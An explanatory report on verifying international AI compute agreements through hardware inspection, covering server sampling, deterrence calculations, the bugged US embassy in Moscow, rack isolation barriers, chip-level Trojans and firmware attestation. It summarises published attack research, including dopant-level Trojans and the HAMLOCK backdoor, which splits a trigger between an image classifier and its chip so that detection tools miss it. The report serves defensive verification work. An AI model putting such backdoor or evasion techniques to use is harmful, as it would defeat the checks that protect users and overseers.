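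Custody records can rule out some explanations for an implant. For example, interception during shipping is implausible if a baseline record from the tray's arrival shows no implant and the prover has held the tray since. As soon as an inspector finds something suspicious, both sides should seal the tray and examine it together, so that neither can add or remove evidence.

The verifier can also draw a second sample. If 1 percent of the fleet is altered, another 300 thorough inspections will probably find more altered servers. Similar implants in trays that arrived in different shipments and passed inspection on arrival would strongly suggest that the operator was responsible. If the second sample is clean, the first implant could still be part of a small operation but would be weak evidence of a large one.

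### When is cheating not worth the risk?

A covert adversary compares what it could gain with what it would lose if caught. Let G be the gain from cheating, R the penalty, and P the chance of detection. If a cheater gets G only when it escapes, its expected result is (1 − P)G − PR. This is zero or less when:

P ≥ G / (G + R)

Karamuk and colleagues use this condition, which requires a penalty of at least nine times the gain when the chance of detection is 10 percent. Cankaya's rule is that the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain. This is slightly stricter because it covers cheaters who keep the gain even when caught, which fits hidden training better.

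The table applies Cankaya's rule to several of the examples above.

| What the prover alters | What the verifier inspects | Chance of detection | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server among 10,000 | 300 servers | 3% | 33 times the gain |
| 1% of racks | 10 racks | 10% | 10 times the gain |
| 5 servers among 1,000 | 100 servers | 41% | 2.4 times the gain |
| 1% of servers | 300 servers, with half of the alterations missed | 78% | 1.3 times the gain |
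| 1% of servers | 300 servers, with none missed | 95% | 1.05 times the gain |

These penalties are calculated as if detection always led to punishment. If the verifier's government accepts the prover's excuses half the time, a 95 percent chance of detection becomes a 48 percent chance of punishment, and the penalty has to be 2.1 times the gain to deter cheating. A credible investigation can therefore deter cheating as effectively as hundreds of extra inspections.

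The gain from tampering is the hardest quantity to estimate. For a company that could lose its export licence, even a 10 percent chance of detection may outweigh the profit from one hidden cluster. A government that expects a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept almost any penalty, so the verifier would need to find the tampering early enough to stop the training.

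## Why are portable standard parts easier to check than a building?

Random sampling works for servers because a data centre has thousands and can spare a few, but it has only one building. A cable or transmitter in the walls, floors or pipes could carry data past a verifier's network taps, just as an implant in a server could. Cankaya writes in his footnote that departures from a design are easier to rule out in standardised, portable parts than in a building's structure, but he doesn't explain why. The most plausible reconstruction of the argument rests on four differences.

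| | A network card | A data-centre building |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Thousands that should be identical | Usually none |
| Design | The maker's files and a reference unit | Drawings that the builders may not have followed exactly |
| Size | Fits in a laboratory X-ray machine | Inspectors can use only what they can carry to the site |
| Replacement | The owner plugs in a spare | Cutting it open damages the only one |

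These differences let an inspector settle doubts about a card that would remain open for a wall or floor. If an X-ray of a network card shows an unexpected piece of metal, the inspector can look at ten more cards, check the maker's drawings, and finally cut the card open. An unexpected piece of metal in a concrete floor might be a cable, a reinforcing bar that the builders moved, or a dropped tool, and the inspector may have to break the floor to find out.

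Random sampling is a poor way to search a floor. Suppose someone has buried a 50-metre cable across a concrete floor measuring 100 by 50 metres. A randomly placed core 10 centimetres wide has about one chance in 1,000 of hitting the cable, so an inspector would have to drill about 3,000 cores for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Radar can narrow the search, but the steel reinforcement in the floor makes the images hard to read.

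### The US embassy in Moscow

The best-documented test of the claim is an office building that the United States began in Moscow in 1979. In 1972, the American and Soviet governments had agreed on terms for new embassies in each other's capitals. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country would build the foundations and structure with materials it supplied.

This gave Soviet intelligence two opportunities to tamper with the building. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) found that Soviet factories had made the building's precast components with no American supervision. At the site, 20 to 30 Seabees, members of the US Navy's construction force, watched 600 to 800 Soviet workers. At its own embassy in Washington, the Soviet Union allowed only concrete poured on site, inspected all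 materials before use, and had about 30 people watching an average of 100 American workers.

Victor Sheymov, a defector from the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, warned the United States in 1980 that the KGB planned to put devices in the concrete and steel beams and to tunnel to the foundations. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, describes the warning in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990). Independent confirmation came in 1982, but work continued until August 1985, when American officials locked the Soviet workers out. Hyde partly blames the delay on American intelligence agencies' confidence that they could find and disarm any device.

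Search teams then worked around the clock, in silence in case the devices were live, and often in the cold and dark. The State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* describes reinforcing bars altered to serve as antennas, unauthorised changes to the roof, and workers caught putting objects in the concrete. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that the workers had also thrown in wrenches, pipes and unconnected diodes to confuse scanners. Such decoys would be much less effective on a circuit board, where the inspector can compare every part with the design.

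Finding devices did not make the building usable. Many were inside structural parts, and Hyde's *Embassy Moscow* (1990) reports that engineers worried that removing them would weaken the building. An investigation headed by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, concluded that the United States did "not yet understand either the technology or the underlying strategy". In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans for the bugging. Strauss replied that if he used the building, people would assume the KGB had not disclosed a quarter of the devices. The Americans had no second, untouched building to check the plans against.

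By 1986 the United States had spent about $23 million of the $65 million budgeted for the office building. Spending on the whole complex, including housing, reached about $137 million by March 1987, according to *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987), a report by the congressional auditor GAO. In 1990 Hyde listed estimates of $202 million to replace the top three floors, $270 million to demolish and rebuild the whole structure, and up to $350 million to finish it and add a secure annex.

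President Reagan had decided in 1988 to demolish the building, but Congress could not agree to pay for it. Contractors with top-secret clearances eventually took the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. It opened in May 2000, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at more than $370 million. The lower floors were used for public functions and less sensitive work, so the United States never had to show that they were free of devices.

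The embassy's portable equipment was much easier to check. In March 1987, after two Marine guards confessed to helping the KGB (one later recanted), the State Department sent 120 crates of communications equipment from the old embassy to Washington for inspection. The same approach had exposed the implants in the embassy's typewriters three years earlier. These cases are the strongest evidence for Cankaya's claim because they involved the same adversary, city and decade as the building. However, although the typewriters were portable, their implants went undetected until someone decided to send them home.

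A treaty verifier would usually arrive after construction, so it would lack even the observations that 20 Seabees made at the embassy. But it could tolerate more leakage than the embassy could. Military voice coders can compress intelligible speech to 2.4 kilobits per second, so a channel slow enough for Cankaya to ignore could have carried conversations out of the embassy. The verifier mainly has to stop much faster channels.

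### Supervising the builders

After Moscow, the State Department gave each embassy construction project a security team with a site security manager, Seabees and cleared American guards. The Seabees watched the work and looked for tampering, while a separate programme protected materials on their way to the site. For the Moscow rebuild, armed American guards escorted materials from Finland. Before anyone could move in, officials had to certify that the project complied with a construction security law.

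Similar rules now cover the rooms and buildings where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705), a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets uniform physical and technical requirements for these spaces. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives detailed instructions. Each project needs a construction security plan and someone responsible for enforcing it. Abroad, depending on the local threat, cleared guards control access to the site and trained surveillance technicians watch workers who lack clearances. Materials that nobody can inspect properly on arrival need a trusted source and secure transport.

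This supervision is expensive, but a person who watches workers tie the steel and pour the concrete can see things that a later inspector could see only by breaking the wall. A verifier could do the same at a new data centre by photographing each section before the concrete covers it, but would need a very large staff. One AI site in Abilene, Texas, had more than 9,000 workers at its peak. At the Soviet ratio of 30 watchers to 100 workers, the verifier would need more than 2,700 people. Existing data centres can't be checked this way because their concrete has already been poured.

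### Separating the servers from the building

A verifier does not have to show that a building is clean if nothing in the building can exchange much data with the servers. In the MIRI post, Cankaya outlines barriers that a verifier could add to a finished data centre around each group of eight racks. They rely on a limit from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

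C is the most data a channel can carry per second, B is the range of frequencies it uses, and S/N is the signal's strength divided by the noise's. Metal and filters weaken the signal, and a jammer adds noise. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

| Path | What experiments or estimates suggest it could carry | Proposed barrier |
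|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 100 kilobits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, using ordinary memory chips | A sheet-metal enclosure, metal sheets between racks, and jammers |
| Vibration in solids | 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel | Air gaps between racks and vibration isolation underneath |
| Power cables | Several megabits per second | Filters and added electrical noise |
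| Electrical signals in coolant | Hundreds of kilobits per second | Electrical grounding, and a gap where the coolant falls through air |
| Optical fibre through a hole in the floor | Far more than any of the others | A tempered-glass plate under each rack |

A millimetre of steel stops almost all radio waves at the relevant frequencies, so the enclosure's weak points are its openings. Cables, air and coolant pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Breaking metal contact between the racks and the enclosure stops electrical signals from crossing, and the air gaps also interrupt vibrations. The coolant falls through air inside a tank, which breaks the column of liquid that could carry sound or an electrical signal. The tank is transparent, so inspectors could also see a cable threaded through the pipe.

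Power is harder to filter because the filter has to let the mains current through. Commercial filters typically also pass frequencies up to several kilohertz. Cankaya calculates that each cable could then carry about 67 kilobits per second if the signal were 100 times stronger than the noise, and that the 64 cables serving eight racks could together carry 4.3 megabits per second. He therefore proposes injecting noise into the cables. Unlike the prover, the verifier knows the noise pattern, so it can subtract the noise and check for a hidden signal.

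The tempered glass plate under the rack protects against someone who tunnels under the data centre and drills up into a server. The surface of tempered glass is compressed and its interior is stretched, so a drill that breaks through the surface shatters the whole plate. The verifier can see the damage without knowing anything about the concrete below. A metal plate between the glass and the rack blocks radio waves.

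The verifier supplies these barriers, which are themselves mostly portable, standard parts. It can keep identical filters and panels for comparison and replace any that look suspicious, which it could not do with the building. It still has to guard the barriers, since someone with a key to the enclosure could carry a flash drive through the door.

Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. For a site with 25,000 compute trays, the total would be $6 million to $26 million, excluding guards and inspections. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers make most of these power filters to order. The estimate and the design are based on three weeks of research, not a built system. They are reasonable evidence that the parts are affordable, but not that the whole arrangement would work, and Cankaya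 expects governments to want to build and attack a prototype first.

### Racks, custom boards and new designs

A modern AI rack is hard to move because it weighs more than a tonne and connects to coolant pipes. An inspector can slide out its compute trays and take them to a laboratory, but the frame, pipes and bus bar would normally stay behind. These parts are harder to inspect than a tray but easier to inspect than a wall, because other racks contain the same parts and the owner can replace them.

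Such racks also strain the barriers. Eight racks drawing 120 kilowatts each give off nearly a megawatt of heat. If coolant carries it all away and warms by 10 °C, about 23 litres have to fall through the tank every second, without drawing in air bubbles that could harm the pumps. The glass plates have to support the racks for years without cracking, since each crack would look like an intrusion. A prototype should test both the coolant flow and the plates.

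Custom boards weaken Cankaya's claim more seriously. A cloud company that designs its own boards may have thousands of identical copies, but if it is the prover, it controls the design files. The verifier can find a board that differs from the others, but it cannot rely on the prover's drawings to show that the shared design is harmless. Strauss had the same problem with the KGB's plans. The verifier would have to work out for itself what every part does, which is much harder than comparing an ordinary NVIDIA board with one from another buyer.

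Frequent design changes reduce the number of useful copies. Each revision of a board needs its own reference unit and list of approved parts, and a prover could put its implants in a rare revision for which the verifier has few clean examples. Buildings change much more slowly, so if a verifier watches a wall being built and records what is inside, that record may remain useful for decades.

Portability can also help a cheater, who can replace a network card in minutes or move its label to another card. Nobody can replace a concrete floor overnight, so although a building is harder to inspect than a part, it is easier to keep under observation once its contents are known.

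### Buildings made in factories

Parts and buildings are becoming less distinct because companies now make large sections of data centres in factories. Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, count more than 1,000 sites that use some factory-built sections, with over 61 gigawatts of capacity. They expect such construction to make up more than 30 percent of operating capacity by the end of 2028. The sections range from wall panels to complete electrical rooms, and some weigh 50,000 pounds (about 23 tonnes).

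When building parts are made in a factory, a verifier has some of the same advantages as with servers. Each building at the Abilene site used about 672 factory-made wall panels. An inspector could compare panels, cut a few open, and ask the factory for replacements. Some new designs also leave less room to hide things. Meta has put up data-centre halls with aluminium frames and fabric walls, which would be much easier to inspect than thick concrete.

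But pieces from different suppliers may have little in common. Bontigui and colleagues identify more than 80 companies in the market and complain that these companies use the word "modular" for entirely different things. Inspecting only a sample of panels may also miss a hidden cable, since a single altered panel could be enough to carry one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one altered panel among 672, inspectors would have to check 639.

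Factory-made parts are not necessarily safer. The KGB tampered with the precast concrete for the US embassy in Moscow at a stage when no American was watching. A prover with its own panel factory would have the same opportunity, so the verifier would need to inspect the panels before installation and choose for itself which ones to open.

Inspections would also have to be quick. Crews at Abilene installed 15 to 20 panels a day, and Bontigui and colleagues estimate that modular construction shortens the building work by seven to nine months. An owner who has paid for that speed will resist inspections that slow the work. In Moscow, even American officials put the construction schedule ahead of security.

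Even the most modular data centre needs a foundation, which workers have to build on site. A verifier would therefore have to either watch them pour it or put barriers between the finished floor and the racks.

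## What if the hardware was altered during manufacture?

The KGB tampered with the concrete for the US embassy in Moscow before it reached the building site, and a server can likewise be altered before it leaves the factory. A seal applied at the factory gate won't reveal an implant that is already on the board. A baseline record will include the implant as part of the normal machine, so later checks against that record won't flag it.

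Comparing units helps only if some of them are clean. If a corrupt worker adds a chip to one board in 1,000, an inspector can see that this board differs from the rest. But comparison won't reveal a chip that someone added to the board's design files, because every unit will have it. Uniform changes are especially likely in chips. A foundry prints circuits using masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and an altered mask changes every chip printed with it.

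If every unit was altered, sampling is easier because the inspector can examine any one of them. But recognising the change is hard, because it requires a reference known to be unaltered and an inspection detailed enough to show the difference.

### Which stages can later checks reach?

Attackers have several opportunities to alter the hardware before a server is complete. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) lists the design stage, where outside suppliers, employees or hackers might interfere; the chip factory; and assembly and shipping, where someone might replace a chip with a copy. The table divides the process further.

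| Stage | Example of an alteration | Reference the verifier needs | Later check that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A hidden function in the circuit's source code | A design that independent experts have reviewed | Expert review, since the finished chip will match its design |
| Fabrication | Altered masks or transistors | The layout files that the designer sent to the foundry | Electron microscopy, which destroys the chip |
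| Packaging | An extra or substitute piece of silicon | Package drawings and a clean sample | X-rays, infrared imaging or teardown |
| Board assembly | An extra component on every board | The board's design files and parts list | Photographs and X-rays |
| Firmware loading | Altered code in a memory chip | Source code and a trusted way to build the firmware from it | Reading the memory chip, or attestation if the root of trust is clean |

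Later checks can detect most changes made from packaging onwards if the verifier has the right reference. For example, the board's design files exist before assembly starts, so comparing a board with them can reveal an extra component even if every board has it. Changes made during fabrication are harder to detect because they are much smaller and lie inside the silicon. If the design itself was changed, there may be no clean reference.

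Which stage matters most depends on the opponent. A company that designs its own chip may worry only about the foreign foundry that makes it. A treaty verifier may also have to distrust the designer, because Cankaya's worst-case prover includes all of a country's domestic companies.

### Two hardware Trojans and the tests they pass

Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon in transistors. There are two types of dopant, and their positions determine how a transistor behaves. Becker and colleagues designed Trojans that change only the type of dopant in a few transistors. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay the same, so an ordinary comparison of the chip with its layout files shows no difference.

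They applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered generator's output depended on only 32 random bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, which makes secret keys produced with it insecure. It still passed NIST's statistical tests of randomness and its own built-in self-test. The self-test processes fixed data and compares a checksum with the expected one, which works well for finding defects but not sabotage. In another design, they changed the power consumption of two logic gates without changing any output, so no test of that chip's outputs could reveal the alteration.

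A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can detect such changes. They removed the layers of a chip down to the contacts, where the wiring meets the transistors. In the microscope images, the brightness of a contact depended on the dopants beneath it, and the researchers could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. Their chip used dopants to hide its design from copiers, a technique that relies on the same principle as the Trojan. However, imaging the contacts can take up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a layer of metal wiring.

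Cankaya therefore overstates the difficulty in calling dopant Trojans nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. They are expensive to detect, and an inspector who images only the wiring will miss them.

Another kind of Trojan can defeat tests that examine a chip and an AI model separately. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. The attacker adjusts the classifier so that up to three of its neurons produce unusually high values when a picture contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square. One circuit in the chip detects those values, and another forces the wrong answer.

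Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the same classifier misclassified fewer than 1 percent of the trigger images on an unaltered chip. Two programs for finding altered models found nothing, and tools that examine individual pictures did about as well as chance. Testing the model and chip together would reveal the backdoor only if the test happened to include the trigger. Some versions could also stay dormant until the chip had processed a set number of pictures.

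Amgain and colleagues call the hardware half undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests. They considered electrical tests impractical because the added circuits increase the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01 percent, less than the normal variation between chips. That argument is reasonable for electrical measurements but does not apply to microscopy, because comparing microscope images with clean layout files should reveal the extra gates that make up the circuits. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that a defence should include checking the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

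HAMLOCK targets specialised chips in products such as phones and cars, and the researchers excluded commercial GPUs and CPUs. Bhunia expects the method to work for language models on custom chips too, but the published tests cover only image classifiers.

There is little public evidence that anyone has used such Trojans. Becker and colleagues said in 2013 that all known examples came from academia. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure boot modules, but acknowledge that there are no widespread reports of attacks on AI accelerators. Since few buyers ever examine a chip's transistors, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that chips are free of Trojans.

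### Comparing real chips with their design files

Endres Puschner and colleagues ran the best public test of microscopic inspection, on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they avoided manufacturing Trojans by having a colleague who had designed the chips change the design files afterwards. The others then searched for mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing what he had changed or where.

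Such chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that perform simple operations such as flipping a bit. The team used chemicals and mechanical tools to expose the lowest layers, took several thousand electron microscope images, aligned them with the design files, and compared the two cell by cell. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged 500 unaltered cells among more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000.

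In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the images and found that better pictures would not be enough to solve the problem at 28 nanometres. Puschner's team had hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and improved software would solve it. Dorschel's team compared cells by the positions of their vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. To reduce noise, they combined 50 examples of each type of cell, then calculated the share of vias that matched between two types. If 12 of 16 vias match, the similarity is 0.75.

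On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of vias. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. In most of these pairs, the two cells have opposite functions. For example, one might pass on a bit unchanged while the other reverses it. A sharper picture of the vias would not help an inspector tell the two cells apart.

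The new method found every change from the 2023 test, but it raised many more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. The 2023 test is too easy, however, because a skilled attacker would choose lookalike cells. To demonstrate this, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of a small processor without manufacturing it. At 28 nanometres, swapping just two cells disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory.

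Designers can prevent this particular attack with little effect on a chip's area or power use. When the researchers banned the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer look like any of the legitimate ones. The ban has to be in place before production, so it cannot help with chips already in data centres. It also depends on the attacker only swapping cells from the standard library and on the original design being clean.

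Current accelerators are far more complex than the chips in these tests. NVIDIA's B200 has 208 billion transistors. If a chip had a billion standard cells, a false alarm rate of one in 3,000 would leave more than 300,000 places to re-examine. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as features shrink, although they have data from only one chip at 28 nanometres and none below. Newer processes also offer more types of cell. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026), TSMC's N3P process has 2.8 times as many as its 5-nanometre generation, and N2P has five times as many. The number of pairs that an inspector might confuse grows roughly with the square of the number of types, so N3P would have about eight times as many pairs and N2P about 25 times as many.

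### Stripping and scanning random chips

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed applying this kind of inspection to a treaty. The designer would disclose the chip's design, and inspectors would choose finished chips at random, remove their layers one by one, and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They would check that the scans match the disclosed layout and that the layout implements the disclosed circuit. Independent experts would also have to search the design for backdoors, because any backdoor in the design would also be in a chip that matches it.

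Chip companies would be reluctant to disclose so much. Baker and colleagues suggest running the comparison on a computer that keeps the design confidential, though both sides would need a reason to trust that computer. They also note that rivals have reportedly stolen much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, so disclosure would do less harm than it seems. For the expert review, they propose attacks by outside teams and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Formal verification takes a lot of work on a complex chip, but they expect progress in AI to reduce that work.

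Inspectors could scan a chip faster by using a separate copy for each layer and examining all the layers at once. A chip with 100 layers would require 100 copies, which would cost about $5.6 million at Cankaya's price of $4 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, not including the microscopes. Baker and colleagues would use additional copies to remove noise, and would scan with instruments that have many electron beams.

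The shortcut works well if every chip has the same alteration, but badly if only a few do. Suppose 1 percent of chips have a change confined to one layer. Inspectors who examine a different layer on each of 100 chips would find the change only 1 percent of the time, because they would see the relevant layer on just one chip. Scanning every layer of all 100 chips would raise the chance to 63 percent but take 100 times as much work.

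Checking that the layout matches the circuit is also difficult. One approach is to rerun the design software and see whether it produces the same layout, but Baker and colleagues point out that this can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and may give a different result each time. The alternative is circuit extraction, which works out the circuit from the layout.

A recent puzzle shows what circuit extraction involves on a small scale. In August 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published the layout of a small chip without its circuit diagram and asked readers to work out what the chip did, according to its *Results from the ASIC puzzle*. outercloud.dev's *Reverse Engineering an ASIC* (2026) describes how two friends solved it by using free software to convert the shapes in the layout into a list of logic gates, then writing programs to trace the connections and simplify the result.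 They had a perfect layout file and a public library of cells, whereas a verifier examining an accelerator would start with a huge number of imperfect photographs and would need a cell library that the foundry normally keeps confidential.

The verifier can reduce the work by scanning only the most important parts, such as the security module that holds the chip's keys. It would also have to check the module's connections, since Baker and colleagues warn that a chip could contain a well-tested module as a decoy. A Trojan elsewhere in the chip could still escape detection.

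### Firmware that vouches for itself

If someone at the factory altered the start-up firmware on which attestation depends, the firmware could report the expected measurements while running something else. Baker and colleagues compare this to a corrupted compiler, which can hide its own changes as it turns source code into software. Requesting another report from the same firmware would not help, because that report could be false too.

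One proposed solution is to strip and scan the part of the chip that stores the firmware, so that inspectors can read the memory without relying on the firmware itself. Inspectors could read only the first piece of start-up code this way, then use it to check the rest. Manufacturers often fix this code permanently in the silicon, which prevents both remote rewriting by an attacker and repair by the owner. If the code is malicious, the parties may have to stop using the chip or reject its keys.

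The verifier also needs to know the correct measurements. If it distrusts the designer, it cannot simply accept the designer's published values. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and prover could simulate a legitimate start-up together on a secure computer and record the results. The designer can also usually sign firmware updates, so the designer could approve a malicious update after the inspection. The parties would need a way to revoke the designer's signing key.

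### Controlling manufacture, or using old chips

Preventing alterations may be easier than finding them. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers authenticate the layout files they send to the foundry, restrict access, and record every change. These precautions are much cheaper than microscopy, but they do not protect against a malicious foundry. Inspectors could supervise production, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but wafers spend months inside sealed machines, where an observer would see very little.

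A government could also use a foundry it trusts. The US Department of Defense has a Trusted Foundry Program for this purpose. For years the program relied on IBM for its most advanced chips, but in 2015 IBM transferred its factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by Abu Dhabi. A new foundry for the most advanced chips would be extremely expensive. TSMC, for example, said in 2025 that it planned to invest a total of $165 billion in Arizona. A state's rival is also likely to suspect any foundry that the state trusts. Trusted foundries are therefore better suited to making a verifier's own equipment than to making accelerators that both sides must trust.

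Another way to avoid deliberate tampering is to use hardware made before anyone had a reason to alter it. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried this for nuclear inspections in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), building a radiation measurement system around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. Its designers could hardly have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later. Someone could still pass off a modern fake as an old chip, but the 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to examine with an ordinary microscope.

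The main drawback of old chips is that they are slow. The 6502 typically ran at about a million clock cycles per second, while a server's 800-gigabit network port can deliver 100,000 bytes per 6502 cycle. An old chip might check a short message or control a lock, but it could not monitor an AI server's traffic.

### Checking one suspect chip with another

A verifier can also assume that any chip may contain a Trojan, run the same calculation on chips from rival suppliers, and compare the results. A Trojan that changes one chip's result will cause a mismatch unless the other chip has a matching Trojan. Baker and colleagues suggest this as a check on the verifier's own hardware.

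Cankaya's system is built around two computers, one brought by the prover and one by the verifier, each trusted only by the side that brought it. Both receive the same records and repeat a sample of the AI work, and no result leaves the room unless the two computers' outputs match. The prover also checks the verifier's network taps. When a tap sends out a hash of the traffic, an optical splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover recalculates the hash to make sure that the tap has not sent out secrets instead.

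This requires at least two sets of checking hardware, and honest machines must produce identical answers. That is difficult in AI because chips may add numbers in different orders and round the results differently. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that gets identical results from several types of GPU by controlling the order of operations, but NVIDIA supplied all of those GPUs. He also cites SAFER PATH, a design for computing safely on chips that may contain Trojans. Its prototype used 30 identical processing cores on one FPGA, so it did not test chips from different suppliers either.

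A malicious computer could leak information by giving wrong answers on purpose, since each blocked result could reveal one bit to the verifier. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of faults. The check would miss a Trojan that stays dormant during the sampled work, because it would cause no mismatch.

Some parts of the system still have to be acceptable to both sides, and Cankaya wants these to contain no digital logic. One example is an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together and can be inspected under a microscope. Another is a data diode, which lets light travel in only one direction. Cankaya recommends making such parts easy to replace so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

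These parts can direct data but cannot process it. The transceivers at each end contain complicated digital chips, which could hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. Cankaya proposes that the prover receive each outgoing message and resend it with its own equipment. The verifier receives a copy of the new signal to confirm that the prover has not changed the content. He aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 percent.

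### Can rivals trust the same chip?

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to developing processors or AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. To show that such a chip is clean, researchers would have to rule out every trick that a well-funded intelligence service might invent. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades, he writes, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronic systems. New AI hardware also takes years to develop, and he wants verification equipment that governments could install within weeks or months.

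Baker and colleagues see more value in trustworthy chips. They think security features inside accelerators could eventually verify claims with the smallest margins of error, and they list open, thoroughly tested designs for those features as a research priority. They accept that this would be a serious technical challenge and that states might have to replace insecure chips already in use.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader case for open chips on November 26, 2026, citing the tampered hardware wallets. Мінфін's *Чипи можуть красти криптовалюту непомітно* (2026) quotes his slogan, "Not your silicon, not your keys". CoinGape's *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs* reports his argument that auditors need a chip's layout files as well as its source code, because the code describes what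 the circuit should do but not what the silicon should look like.

Buterin expects specialist auditors, journalists and civil society groups to do most of the inspecting. They could start with Huang's infrared method. *Name that Ware, January 2023* (bunniestudios, 2023) argues that this method, with an open design and some other safeguards, could rule out most ways of secretly changing a processor's instructions. Finding subtler alterations could still require destroying the chip.

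Open chips perform far worse than AI accelerators. The manufacturing processes Buterin lists have feature sizes between 55 and 180 nanometres, and he considers about 25 nanometres a feasible long-term goal. According to CoinGape, the American chip maker SkyWater still describes the design kit for its open 130-nanometre process as an experimental preview that is not ready for production. At 25 nanometres, designers would probably also have to deal with lookalike cells. A public cell library would make this easier, because Dorschel and colleagues can calculate how similar cells are from the library files, without photographing a chip.

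For accelerators, Cankaya's advice is the better guide for now. Published tests of microscopic inspection have covered only much older and smaller chips, and his argument about time would hold even if microscopes improved quickly. His case is weaker for small, slow chips. His own system needs simple computers to compare hashes and control what information leaves the room, and an open chip could do some of that work. Such chips are cheap, so the main cost of destroying a large sample for inspection would be microscope time.
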